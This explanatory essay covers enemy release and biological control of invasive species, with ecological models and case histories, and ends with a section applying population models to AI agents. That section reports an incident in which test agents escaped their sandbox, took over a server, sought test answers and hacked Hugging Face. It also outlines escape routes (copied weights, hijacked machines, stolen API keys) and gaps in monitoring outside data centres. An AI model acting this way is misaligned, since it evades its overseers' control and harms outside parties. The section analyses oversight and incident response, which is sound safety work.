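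Xirocostas and colleagues found no effect of time in Australia, but they measured leaf damage, not the number of enemy species, and their 16 plants are too few to reveal a modest trend. European settlement there began only in 1788, so the plants have probably had less than the 306 years that Schulte and colleagues estimate non-woody plants need to match natives in Europe. But release in the Australian survey was more than sixfold, which is hard to reconcile with Hawkes's finding unless enemies accumulate much more slowly in Australia or on these species.

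Following the same populations for decades avoids comparing unlike species. However, most invasion studies last less than four years, and researchers rarely have data from both before and after a disease appears. Japanese stiltgrass is one of the few invaders for which they have such data.

### Stiltgrass and its leaf fungi

Stiltgrass (*Microstegium vimineum*) is an Asian grass that has invaded forests across much of the eastern United States. *Non-native Microstegium vimineum populations collapse with fungal leaf spot disease outbreak* (2020) describes populations in North Carolina and Georgia that were expanding widely between 2009 and 2011. In 2011 the researchers noticed leaf lesions from a *Bipolaris* fungus on several of them. By 2019 these expanding populations had declined. Where the disease was most extensive, populations had shrunk most and plants produced fewer seeds. Native plants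 appeared to fill the gaps.

This is the sequence that enemy accumulation predicts, in the same places and the same species, but it doesn't prove that the fungus caused the decline. A run of bad seasons or a thickening tree canopy could have weakened the grass and made it more prone to disease, which would also make the declines worst where disease was worst. Two visits eight years apart can't show whether the decline began before or after the infection.

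*Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species* (2016) reports an experiment that supplies some of the missing evidence. According to the paper, the fungi on the grass were several species in a single genus, some only recently described or not yet described, that had built up over time. The grass performed better when the researchers suppressed the fungi in the field, so the fungi do harm it under natural conditions.

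The experiment didn't follow populations to collapse, and better performance by individual plants doesn't establish that a population will grow, as the case of houndstongue shows. The resurvey recorded the collapse but not its cause. Together, the two studies make a good case that disease contributed to stiltgrass's decline at those sites, but they don't establish how much. The grass was still spreading in the north-eastern United States when the resurvey was published, so a species can decline in one region while spreading in another.

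### Why more enemies may not mean fewer invaders

Stiltgrass seems unusual. According to Goss and colleagues, pathogens have rarely been shown to regulate populations of invasive plants, although disease often limits crop yields. They suggest this is partly because few people have looked. Plant pathologists work mostly on crops, and a disease that halves the seed set of a weed in a forest may go unnoticed.

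Invasive plants also differ from crops in ways that should protect them from new diseases. In 1970 a fungus destroyed 15% of the US corn crop because seed companies had bred the same trait into most hybrids, and that trait also made them susceptible. An invasive plant introduced many times from different places can have much more genetic variety than a field of corn, so some of its plants may resist a new disease. It also often grows in scattered patches, some of which the disease may not reach.

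Seeds in the soil provide another buffer. If a disease destroys 90% of one year's seeds, but half of the next year's seedlings would normally come from older seeds, the number of seedlings drops by only 45%. Because the older seeds come from plants that grew before the disease began selecting for resistance, they slow the evolution of resistance, but they also give the population time to recover if the epidemic passes. If the disease returns every year, the store of old seeds eventually runs out.

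An invader can do well despite severe enemies in the soil, as Chinese tallow does. Nijjer, Rogers and Siemann compared it with several native trees in a pot experiment, and they describe it as a successful invader with strong negative soil feedback, apparently caused by pathogenic fungi specific to it. The usual expectation is the reverse, that soil organisms hold back native plants more than invaders. Fungi that accumulate around a parent tree may keep its seedlings from growing there without stopping the species from spreading into new ground.

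Schulte and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale. The most widespread introduced plants had the most enemies, whereas they should have had the fewest if light attack made plants successful. Release may still have helped these plants at the start, but gaining enemies hasn't kept them from becoming widespread. Schulte and colleagues add that a widespread plant isn't necessarily harmful, and that their data can't directly test enemy release.

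### When the invader's enemies harm its neighbours

*Pathogen accumulation and long-term dynamics of plant invasions* (Flory and Clay, 2013) describes two possible outcomes. Pathogens may suppress the invader and let native species recover, or they may build up on the invader and spread to the natives, making the invasion worse. The second outcome is *enemy spillover*, which some authors call *spillback* when the enemy is native.

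*When the novelty wears off* argues that spillover is likely for the most successful invaders, because they grow fast enough to replace the tissue that shared generalists eat, while slower-growing natives can't. The paper supports this with a Lotka–Volterra model, a set of equations for how the numbers of interacting species change over time. In the model, an enemy eats two plants that don't compete with each other. The native has a higher carrying capacity, and the invader has a higher growth rate.

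Equations of this kind, with numbers invented for illustration, show how it works. *N* is the number of native plants, *I* the number of invaders and *E* the number of enemies:

Yearly growth per native = 0.5 × (1 − *N*/1,000) − 0.01 × *E*

Yearly growth per invader = 1.2 × (1 − *I*/600) − 0.01 × *E*

Yearly growth per enemy = 0.0005 × (*N* + *I*) − 0.2

The first part of each plant's equation is its growth without enemies, which falls to zero at its carrying capacity of 1,000 or 600. The second part is its losses to enemies. Each enemy does the same damage to either plant, so the invader has no advantage in how heavily enemies attack it. The enemies' numbers rise and fall with their food supply.

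| Species present | Natives | Invaders | Enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plants, no enemies | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Native and enemies | 400 | 0 | 30 |
| Both plants and enemies | 40 | 360 | 48 |

Without enemies, both plant species reach their carrying capacities. If the invader is absent, the populations settle at 400 native plants and 30 enemies. Enemy numbers are steady only when there are 400 plants in all, because 0.0005 × (*N* + *I*) then equals 0.2.

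A few invaders then arrive. With 30 enemies present, the invaders lose 0.3 per plant a year to them but could grow by up to 1.2, so they multiply. There are now more than 400 plants, so the enemies multiply too. Both plant species then suffer heavier losses, but the native can't grow by more than 0.5 per plant a year and soon loses more than it gains. Its numbers fall until there are again 400 plants in total, of which 360 are invaders. The native population has fallen by 90%, even though the invader takes none of its light, water or space.

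Ecologists call this *apparent competition*, because a survey would show one plant declining as the other increased, as if they were competing. The outcome depends on the invader's growth rate. If it were 0.5, the same as the native's, the native would fall only from 400 to 250. If it were 1.5 or more, the native would disappear. A newcomer with a growth rate below 0.3 couldn't establish, because the enemies that live on the native would remove it faster than it could grow. The same model therefore produces biotic resistance when the newcomer grows slowly and spillover when it grows fast.

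*When the novelty wears off* suggests that such enemies may be "hidden allies" of the invader, but in this model they harm it, leaving it with 360 plants instead of 600. Enemies can help an invader only if the two plants compete and the invader gains more from the light or soil freed by the native's losses than it loses in leaves. The paper's interactive version of the model lets users add competition, and the paper cites experiments in which enemies held back invaders grown alone but had a neutral or even positive effect on those grown among natives.

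The model also leaves out the enemies' own predators. If birds or parasitoids kept the generalists at about 30 regardless of the supply of plants, the native would stay at 400 and there would be no spillover. *When the novelty wears off* limits the argument to invaders that reach a large biomass, since a sparse plant can't feed enough enemies to matter.

An eight-year field experiment on Canada goldenrod, described in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, fits part of the argument. Insects above and below ground helped the invader establish and grow because they fed mostly on the native plants competing with it. But this preference could have helped the goldenrod even if it hadn't added any insects to the area, whereas spillover requires the invader to increase the number of enemies.

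Enemies can also harm the invader more than its neighbours. Goss and colleagues mention a powdery mildew that reduces the fitness of invasive garlic mustard in south-western Ohio but does not harm susceptible native plants, because they reproduce earlier in the season. Stiltgrass may be another case, since natives apparently replaced it where it declined. *Effects of pathogen accumulation on native-invasive plant interactions*, a conference abstract, contrasts stiltgrass with the few other communities studied, where pathogen accumulation either let the invader and natives coexist or suppressed the natives.

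An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by removing enemies from native plants near the invader and far from it. If the invader feeds enemies that then spread to native plants, the natives near it should benefit more from the removal. If the enemies mainly restrain the invader, removing them should let it grow more and leave the natives worse off.

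## Biological control: bringing the old enemies back

Introduced species can take centuries to gain new enemies on their own. In *classical biological control*, people speed this up by importing an enemy from an invader's native range to reduce the invader's population permanently. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* calls enemy release the theoretical foundation of the practice. People also use the argument in reverse, taking each successful programme as evidence that the invader spread because it had escaped its enemies.

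The practice began by mistake. According to *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018), someone brought the wrong species of cochineal insect from Brazil to India in 1795 to make dye. The insect ate a prickly pear that had become a weed, and in the 19th century people moved it to southern India and Sri Lanka to kill the plant.

### From survey to release

Researchers first find out where the invader came from by comparing museum specimens and, more recently, DNA. They then search that region for enemies, preferably in places with a similar climate to the invaded area.

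Dozens of species may turn up, and testing each one is slow and expensive. *Classical biological control* (Müller-Schärer and Schaffner, 2008) describes two older strategies. Under the *lottery* model, researchers release many enemies in the hope that one will be effective. Under the *cumulative stress* model, they release several because different kinds of attack add up. Both have lost favour because every extra introduction adds risk. Researchers now use population models, like the one for houndstongue, to try to work out beforehand which life stage an enemy would have to damage to reduce the weed's numbers.

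The choice of enemy also depends on what people want from the programme. South Africans grow Australian acacias commercially, but the trees also invade native shrubland. Researchers therefore imported only seed-eating insects, which slow the trees' spread but leave the plantations standing.

Researchers next test what else the enemy will attack. They start with the weed's closest relatives and then move to more distant ones, because insects with narrow diets usually feed on related plants. In a *no-choice* test, they cage the insect with a single plant species, so it must eat that species or starve. In a choice test, they offer the weed as well. Caged insects often eat plants that they ignore in the field. For example, *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) describes three American leaf beetles that fed on eggplant in South African laboratories, although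 nobody had recorded them as eggplant pests at home. South Africa released them against two invasive nightshades, and the only eggplant attack the review reports was by one of the species, in a single private patch.

Researchers test the insects in quarantine so that none can escape before the tests are finished. They also use quarantine to remove the insects' own parasitoids and diseases, usually by rearing at least one generation in the laboratory and releasing only healthy offspring. The released insects therefore start out in the new country without many of their own enemies.

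Once regulators approve an agent, staff release it at a few sites and leave it to breed and spread. They should then count both the agent and the weed for years, and ideally also count the weed at sites without the agent, to distinguish the agent's effect from that of a long drought.

### Why the agent doesn't finish off its host

An agent that feeds only on the weed depends on it for survival. A simpler version of the spillover model, with one plant, one enemy and new invented numbers, shows what follows. *N* is the number of weed plants per hectare and *E* the number of beetles that eat them:

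Yearly growth per plant = 1 × (1 − *N*/10,000) − 0.001 × *E*

Yearly growth per beetle = 0.0005 × *N* − 0.5

Without beetles, the weed levels off at 10,000 plants. The beetle population is steady only when 0.0005 × *N* equals 0.5, which means 1,000 plants. The weed holds steady at that number when there are 900 beetles. The beetles have then reduced the weed by 90%, but if it drops below 1,000 plants, they die faster than they breed and the weed recovers.

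The number of plants at balance depends on how many the beetles need, and the weed's growth rate doesn't affect it. If the weed grew twice as fast, there would be 1,800 beetles and still 1,000 plants. A generalist, by contrast, could live on other species while the weed was scarce, so its numbers wouldn't fall, and it might eat the last plant.

In the model, the first beetles find ten times as many plants as they need, so they multiply far beyond 900 and cut the weed well below 1,000 before they starve. Both populations then rise and fall in shrinking cycles until they settle. A small field could lose every plant in the first crash, but across a whole region the weed survives as buried seeds and in patches that the beetles haven't found.

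### Prickly pear in Australia

Settlers brought American prickly pear cacti to Australia, where the plants overran 24.3 million hectares of New South Wales and Queensland, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Prickly pear eradication*. In 1914, researchers released a cochineal insect that destroyed most of the drooping prickly pear but didn't control the common prickly pear, which covered far more land. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, reports that entomologists searched 15 countries between 1920 and 1935, imported 52 insect species for testing and released 12.

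One of the 12 was *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a moth from Argentina whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads and let in bacteria that rot them. It was first released in 1926. By 1933, by the museum's figures, people had regained about 80% of the infested land in Queensland and 50–60% in New South Wales. According to a chapter from UC Riverside, almost 90% of the original stands were gone by 1934.

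The cactus and moth populations also rose and fell as in the model. In the early 1930s the caterpillars ran out of food and died in large numbers, and the cactus grew back from its roots. Within a couple of years the moths had recovered and destroyed most of the regrowth. Prickly pear still grows in Australia, mostly as scattered plants.

Staff distributed more than 2.7 billion of the moth's eggs between 1925 and 1933, according to UC Riverside, and *Understanding the Ghost of Cactoblastis Past* (2007) argues that this effort was critical to how quickly the cactus was controlled. But the moth may not have been the main cause. Hoffmann, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Biocontrol of a prickly pear cactus in South Africa*, followed the same cactus species for many years in Kruger National Park and concluded that cochineal insects, which Australia had also released, were and are the main cause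 of control in both countries. Their measurements come from South Africa, so the claim about Australia in the 1930s is an inference. It is hard to refute from the Australian programme's records, though, because the programme released several enemies in the same years and kept no comparison areas without the moth.

### St John's wort in California

St John's wort, a European herb that poisons livestock, had spread over about 800,000 hectares of Californian rangeland by the mid-1940s. In 1945 and 1946 American entomologists released two European leaf beetles, *Chrysolina hyperici* and *Chrysolina quadrigemina*, which Australia had already imported to control the weed. *C. quadrigemina* did most of the damage to the plant. Its larvae strip the low winter growth, so the plant enters the dry summer with too few roots to survive. Carl Huffaker and C. E. Kennett, who followed the vegetation for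 ten years, reported that the weed had fallen to less than 1% of its former abundance.

The remaining plants grew mainly in shade, where the beetles laid fewer eggs. The beetles had removed the plant from the open ground where it grew best, but an ecologist who came to California in 1960 without knowing this history would have found a rare plant in shady places with a few beetles on it, and would naturally have concluded that it preferred shade and that the beetles hardly mattered. Enemies could be restricting many species in their native ranges in the same way, and a survey of damage there would miss it. Only an experiment that keeps the enemies out, like the one with *Clidemia* in Costa Rica, can show where the host would grow without them.

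### The cassava mealybug in Africa

The cassava mealybug, a sap-sucking South American insect, appeared in central Africa in the early 1970s and spread across the continent's cassava belt. Farmers lost up to about 80% of their root harvest in bad outbreaks.

Researchers first searched northern South America, where they found a mealybug that looked like the African one. It was a different species, and its parasitoids would not breed on the African pest. In 1981 Anthony Bellotti found the right mealybug in Paraguay, where it was scarce. Researchers collected its parasitoids and sent them through quarantine in Britain to Nigeria. One was *Anagyrus lopezi*, a wasp a few millimetres long that lays its eggs in mealybugs.

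Hans Herren, Peter Neuenschwander and others at the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture released the wasp in Nigeria in late 1981, and by about 1990 it had established itself in some 25 countries. Mealybug numbers at the first release sites fell from more than 100 per shoot tip to fewer than 20 and stayed low. Researchers who surveyed farms in Ghana and Ivory Coast estimated that the wasp saved about 2.5 tonnes of roots per hectare in the savanna zone.

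These declines could have had other causes, such as a few wet years, since heavy rain washes mealybugs off plants. To test this, Neuenschwander's team used cages and insecticide to keep the wasps away from some plants. Mealybugs multiplied far more on those plants than on exposed ones.

Control failed in a small share of fields, mostly on poor sandy soil. One explanation is that mealybugs on stunted plants stay small, and the wasp lays mostly male eggs in small hosts, so too few egg-laying females emerge to keep up with the pest.

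### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Victoria in 1859, and their descendants reached several hundred million. In 1950 government scientists released the myxoma virus, which mosquitoes and fleas carry between rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. By common estimates the population fell from around 600 million to 100 million within a few years.

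Then the virus changed. Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested wild samples of the virus on laboratory rabbits with no history of exposure, so any difference in death rate had to come from the virus. Within a few years, strains that killed 70–95% of these rabbits had become more common than the original strain.

The reason is *D* in the formula *b* × *N* × *D*, the number of days for which an infected animal can pass on a disease. Suppose that a rabbit can infect mosquitoes from the sixth day after it is infected. If the original strain kills it on day 12, mosquitoes have six days to pick up the virus. If a milder strain lets it live until day 24, they have 18 days, and the milder strain spreads to three times as many rabbits. Even milder strains spread less, because they put less virus into the skin, where mosquitoes feed, and the rabbit recovers sooner.

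The rabbits also evolved resistance. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young wild rabbits after each epidemic and infected them in the laboratory with the same standard strain of the virus. It killed about 90% of rabbits from before the first epidemic but fewer than a third of those born after seven epidemics. Rabbits with some inherited resistance had left far more descendants than their neighbours. Selection had also spread mild fenbush plants once their beetle was gone, but in the rabbits it strengthened a defence instead of weakening one.

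Rabbit numbers rose again but stayed below their earlier level. In a later experiment near Urana, researchers immunised wild rabbits with a mild strain and the population rose several-fold, so the virus was still suppressing rabbit numbers decades after its release. Imported insects might also become less effective if weeds evolve better defences, as ragwort may have begun to do after the cinnabar moth returned.

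### How often it works

These four programmes are famous because they worked. Three large reviews give a broader picture, but each measures something different.

Stiling and Cornelissen (2005), in *What makes a successful biocontrol agent?*, combined 145 studies to compare weeds and pests exposed to biocontrol agents with others that weren't, without setting a threshold for success. They reported that agents reduced weed biomass by 82%, weed seed production by 89%, and pest abundance by 130%. The last figure can't be an ordinary percentage, because a population can't lose more than all its members. If the figures are log ratios multiplied by 100, pest abundance fell by about 73% and weed biomass by about 56%. The agents clearly reduced both weeds and pests, but the size of the reductions is uncertain.

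In *The effectiveness of classical biological control of invasive plants*, Clewley, Eschen and colleagues (2012) also averaged effects without a threshold. Across 61 studies published between 2000 and 2011, agents reduced the density of the target weed by 56%, its mass by 37% and its seed production by 42%. The diversity of other plants rose by 88% at release sites, though few studies recorded whether the additional species were natives or other weeds.

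Both reviews rely on existing studies, which probably underrepresent failed releases because few people spend years measuring an insect that died out in its first winter. Schwarzländer and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a catalogue of every known release against weeds up to 2012.

| Outcome | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 1,555 | 100% |
| Agent established | 982 | 63% |
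| Medium, variable or heavy impact | 503 | 32% |
| Heavy impact | 225 | 14% |

*Heavy* means that people have little or no further need for other methods of control, such as herbicide, and *medium* means that they need them less. *Variable* means heavy in some places and weaker in others. (The catalogue's editors judged 42 of the established releases too recent to classify.)

A weed counted as controlled in a country or region if any release there had at least one of these three levels of impact. By that standard, 115 of the 175 target weeds, or 66%, have been controlled somewhere. A weed can therefore count as controlled even if a dozen earlier releases failed and people still spray it every other year. All 25 target cacti were controlled, and without them the figure is 90 of 150, or 60%.

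Stricter definitions give lower figures. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* reports 57 weeds under partial or complete control, counting only heavy impact across at least a region. Schwarzländer and colleagues mention another analysis, based on an older edition of the catalogue, which found that 39% of weeds were controlled.

Success rates depend as much on whether one counts introduced enemies or target pests as on how one defines success. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* reports that 62% of the enemy species used against weeds and 74% of those used against insects and other arthropods achieved no control. For insect pests, Seehausen (2021) reports success for only about 10% of introduced agents but control of 29% of target pests. The second figure can be higher because people usually try several agents against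 the same pest. If each of four agents had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed 34% of the time.

All these ratings rest partly on the judgement of people who run the programmes. The Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review of more than 425 papers on insects released against weeds. Fewer than 3% of the papers had a design that could detect a decline in the weed and also found a measurable effect. Few of the claimed successes therefore have the kind of evidence that exists for the cassava mealybug, but this doesn't mean that 97% of agents failed, because a badly designed study can't show failure either.

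### Does control show that escape caused the invasion?

When a biological control agent works, it shows that an enemy can suppress an invader, but not that the invader became abundant because it lacked that enemy or others like it. An enemy can also control an invader that became abundant for other reasons.

Two of the four cases can't support the hypothesis, because the invader had not escaped from the enemy used against it. The common prickly pear is native to the lands around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, while the moth *Cactoblastis* comes from Argentina and its neighbours, so the cactus had never lived with it. The natural hosts of the myxoma virus are American rabbits of another genus, in which it causes little illness. Wild rabbits in Europe first encountered the virus in the 1950s, after a French landowner released it, and it killed most of the rabbits in France. Both agents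 may have been so destructive because their hosts had no history of defending themselves against them.

Even an enemy from the weed's native range may affect it differently abroad. Colautti and colleagues point out that a control agent is itself an introduced species and can gain from leaving its own enemies and competitors behind. In the beetle model, suppose that parasitoids and birds at home raise the beetles' yearly death rate from 0.5 to 4.5. The beetles then need 9,000 plants to sustain themselves instead of 1,000, and only 100 beetles live on them. Losing the beetles would let the weed rise from 9,000 plants to 10,000, a gain of 11%. Reintroducing the beetles without their enemies would cut it to 1,000, a drop of 90%. Using that drop to measure enemy release would greatly overestimate it.

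Something like this seems to have happened with leafy spurge, a Eurasian weed in North America. Müller-Schärer and Schaffner report that one of the flea beetles released against it reaches hundreds of adults per square metre there, at least a hundred times the density it reaches in its native range. They think the beetle is unlikely to regulate leafy spurge in the native range. In their view, biological control doesn't aim to restore the enemy pressure of the native range, and it can work against weeds that became invasive for reasons other than escaping their enemies.

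Biotic resistance can hinder imported enemies as well as invaders. *Role of Biological Control in Management of Invasive Exotic Arthropod Pests*, a review of programmes in India, reports that local parasitoids made some agents introduced against weeds less effective, and that parasitoids attacking other parasitoids did the same to some enemies of insect pests.

Failures are as hard to interpret. Colautti and colleagues cite estimates that about 40–80% of agents fail to control their hosts, and use them to question how much enemies explain. But failures could be common even if the hypothesis were right about every weed. Suppose each weed lost ten enemies in the move, only one of which had held it down, and researchers pick four of the ten without knowing which one matters. They will miss it 60% of the time. Some of the right agents will also die out because the climate doesn't suit them or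 too few were released. A failure counts against the hypothesis only if the agent that people suspected of limiting the weed at home becomes as common in the new range as it was at home and still doesn't control the weed.

Successful biological control would be strong evidence for enemy release if exclusion experiments had first shown that the enemy limited its host in the native range, and if the enemy then reduced the invader to its native density without becoming more abundant than it was at home. No case here meets all of these conditions. The cassava mealybug comes closest. It was scarce in Paraguay, the wasp used to control it was an old enemy, and exclusion experiments in Africa confirmed the wasp's effect. But other enemies also attacked the mealybug in South America, so the wasp may not have been what kept it scarce there.

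### Harm to other species

The most serious case among weed agents also involves *Cactoblastis*. It was released on Caribbean islands in 1957 to control native prickly pears that farmers considered weeds. The moth later reached Florida, either by flying or in shipments of nursery plants, and it now threatens native cacti there, including a critically endangered species. *The power of biocontrol for understanding invasions*, a 2013 conference abstract, describes it as invasive along the Gulf coast and spreading west, where it threatens more native cacti and agriculture. Hinz and colleagues think its arrival in the United States should have been anticipated. An agent that breeds and spreads by itself can move beyond the country that approved it, and nobody has a reliable way to recall it.

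Hinz and colleagues collected every known case in which a weed agent attacked a native or useful plant in the field. Of 457 agents that people released up to 2008, 60 had done so, including the two beetles that California used against St John's wort. The attacks were of three main kinds:

- In *collateral damage* (14% of 132 cases), starving agents chewed unrelated plants for a few days or weeks after eating all the weed.
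- In *spillover* (44%), agents fed on relatives of the weed but couldn't maintain a population on them once the weed was gone.
- In *sustained attack* (33%), agents lived on the other plant permanently.

A European weevil that Canada released against houndstongue in 1997 spilled over to feed on a native relative of the plant. The attack didn't persist at sites without houndstongue, and in population models, only houndstongue's growth rate fell below the level needed for the population to replace itself.

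Sustained attack is the dangerous kind because the agent no longer depends on the weed and can keep reducing a rarer plant's numbers without starving. Apart from *Cactoblastis*, Hinz and colleagues name two agents that could reduce whole populations of other plants, both of them weevils that eat thistle seeds. In North America they attack native thistles, including the threatened Pitcher's thistle, and models predict that this will hasten its extinction. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded the damage of 43 agents on 140 plants and likewise found serious harm to be rare. However, few studies have measured effects on the populations of the other plants, so some harm may have gone undetected.

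These figures leave out two sources of harm. First, an agent can affect species that it never eats. In Montana, gall flies released against spotted knapweed became abundant without controlling it. Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway found that deer mice ate the fly larvae over winter, became more numerous, and then ate more seeds of native plants. Second, the figures cover only enemies of weeds. Some of the worst outcomes came from generalist predators released against animals, such as the cane toad, which Queensland imported in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane. It didn't control the beetles, and it poisons native predators that try to eat it.

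Until about 1960, researchers either did no host tests or checked only that an agent would not attack crops. From the 1960s they tested close relatives of the weed, mostly from its native range. Since about 1990 they have increasingly tested plants native to the country where the agent will be released. The early rules allowed researchers to release the first thistle weevil in the 1960s after testing it on only one native North American thistle, in feeding trials with adults, even though field surveys had already found it on several genera of thistle in Europe.

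The share of agents that caused sustained attacks on non-target plants fell from 12% before 1960 to 1% in 1991–2008. The share that attacked any non-target plant fell from 18% to 10%, though the evidence for that drop is slightly weaker (*p* = 0.06). Part of the improvement may exist only because newer agents have had less time to be caught. But the laboratory tests perform well. Of the 62 cases that researchers hadn't predicted, 58 involved untested plants and only four involved plants that had seemed safe in testing. Three-quarters of all cases were on plants in the same family as the weed, so its close relatives are the ones to test.

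Testing more relatives takes longer, and regulators have become more cautious, especially in the United States after the damage to thistles and cacti. Programmes released 133 new species of weed-control agent in the 1990s and 61 in the 2000s. Schwarzländer and colleagues attribute the decline partly to this caution and, in Australia, mostly to funding cuts.

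## What stops an AI agent inside a monitored data centre and outside it

Population models like the one for the weed and its beetles can describe anything that multiplies and dies off. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply one to *AI agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. (They are unrelated to the agents of biological control.) In this model, a population of AI agents grows when its members start new ones. It shrinks when agents use up their computing budgets, lose access to something they need, or are shut down by defenders.

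The limits on an agent depend on where it runs. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems mostly run them in data centres, on computers they can watch and switch off. An agent running anywhere else would face only the protections that the owners of other computers and services happen to have. ("Would AI agents beyond monitoring meet defences adapted to them?" considers whether this difference amounts to enemy release.)

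### Ways out of a developer's oversight

An agent has two parts. The *model* is a large set of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer sets by training. The *harness* is ordinary software that carries out the commands in the model's output and feeds the results back to the model. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The weights of one model in the copying tests described below take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

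Crawley and Tanaka describe three routes by which agents could start more agents without permission:

- An agent could copy its own weights out of the developer's systems and run them on another computer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has studied this in fictional test scenarios.
- It could break into somebody else's computer and run an *open-weight* model there, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.
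- It could use a stolen API key, a kind of password that lets software use a company's AI models over the internet and bills the key's owner.

A person could do any of these things on purpose, too.

The route determines who can step in. With copied weights, the developer knows the model well but can't see what it is doing or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer gave up that control when it published the weights, and the new agent may run on a different model from the agent that started it. With a stolen key, the model stays in the company's data centre and only the harness runs elsewhere, so the company can still watch the model's output and cancel the key.

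Downloading an open-weight model wouldn't look unusual. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, in which open models accounted for about a third of all use in late 2025. Secretly using other people's computers isn't new, and Crawley and Tanaka give the example of criminals who mine cryptocurrency on hacked machines.

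### The limits in each setting

In this table, a "specific" limit is built for AI models, usually those of one company, and a "general" limit works on any program, intruder or customer.

| Limit | Where it applies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | Inside and outside | Specific |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning | Inside | Specific |
| A second model that reviews risky commands | Inside | Specific |
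| Isolated computers and blocked internet access | Inside | General |
| Computing budgets | Inside | General |
| Shutdown by the developer's staff | Inside | General |
| An AI provider's filters and abuse detection | Outside, if the agent uses a stolen key | Specific |
| Cancelled passwords and keys | Outside | General |
| Ordinary security software and staff | Outside | General |
| Payment checks | Outside | General |
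| Suspicious people | Outside | General |

Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, a text called the *chain of thought*. Inside a data centre, a monitor can check this text for signs of cheating or a planned break-in and alert staff. This check is hard to replace outside the data centre, because only whoever runs the model has the text. The owner of a website under attack sees only the commands that arrive.

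Payment limits agents because running a model takes expensive hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the cost of renting a machine at $5 to $8 an hour for the largest model they ran themselves, and $1 to $2 for smaller ones. Running the largest continuously for a month would cost about $3,600 to $5,800, and somebody has to pay from an account that the rental company can check. An agent on a hacked computer pays nothing, but it has to stay hidden from the computer's owner.

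### How quickly people noticed the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through flaws in a server that supplied them with software, then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

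OpenAI also published a technical report with the dates of the alarms.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the software server. Around this time an OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network. Staff trace this to the test, and the on-call responders advise that they needn't stop it. |
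| 5 July | After agents crash the software server, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July | A third alarm goes off at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the tests. |
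| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents first ran commands on its servers on Saturday 11 July, so detection took at most about four days. OpenAI took nine days from that Saturday to understand what its agents had done. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had obtained and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

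Hugging Face's general defences included a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The system wasn't built to recognise a particular attacker, and the company couldn't tell which model it was facing. The company repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, and reported the attack to the police. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

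When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

The agents carried out thousands of actions, which leaves many traces and could have made them easier to notice. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, described the agent as somewhat cautious and not trying to break things (Fortune, 2026). This could have made the agents harder to notice, because an owner has less reason to look for an intruder that causes no visible damage.

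SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and independence were new but its methods were not, so the usual precautions still apply. Elastic, which sells security software, claims that its existing rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, but that doesn't show they would have stopped it. General defences also depend on people using them. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, which the owners could have cancelled if they had noticed.

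Inside OpenAI, general security tools raised all three alarms in the table. The monitors that read a model's reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it refined its monitoring methods with hindsight, so they may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. In early experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness from its commercial products could cut its models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold.

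An alarm is only useful if staff act on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Most of the evidence about the earlier signs comes from OpenAI itself. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

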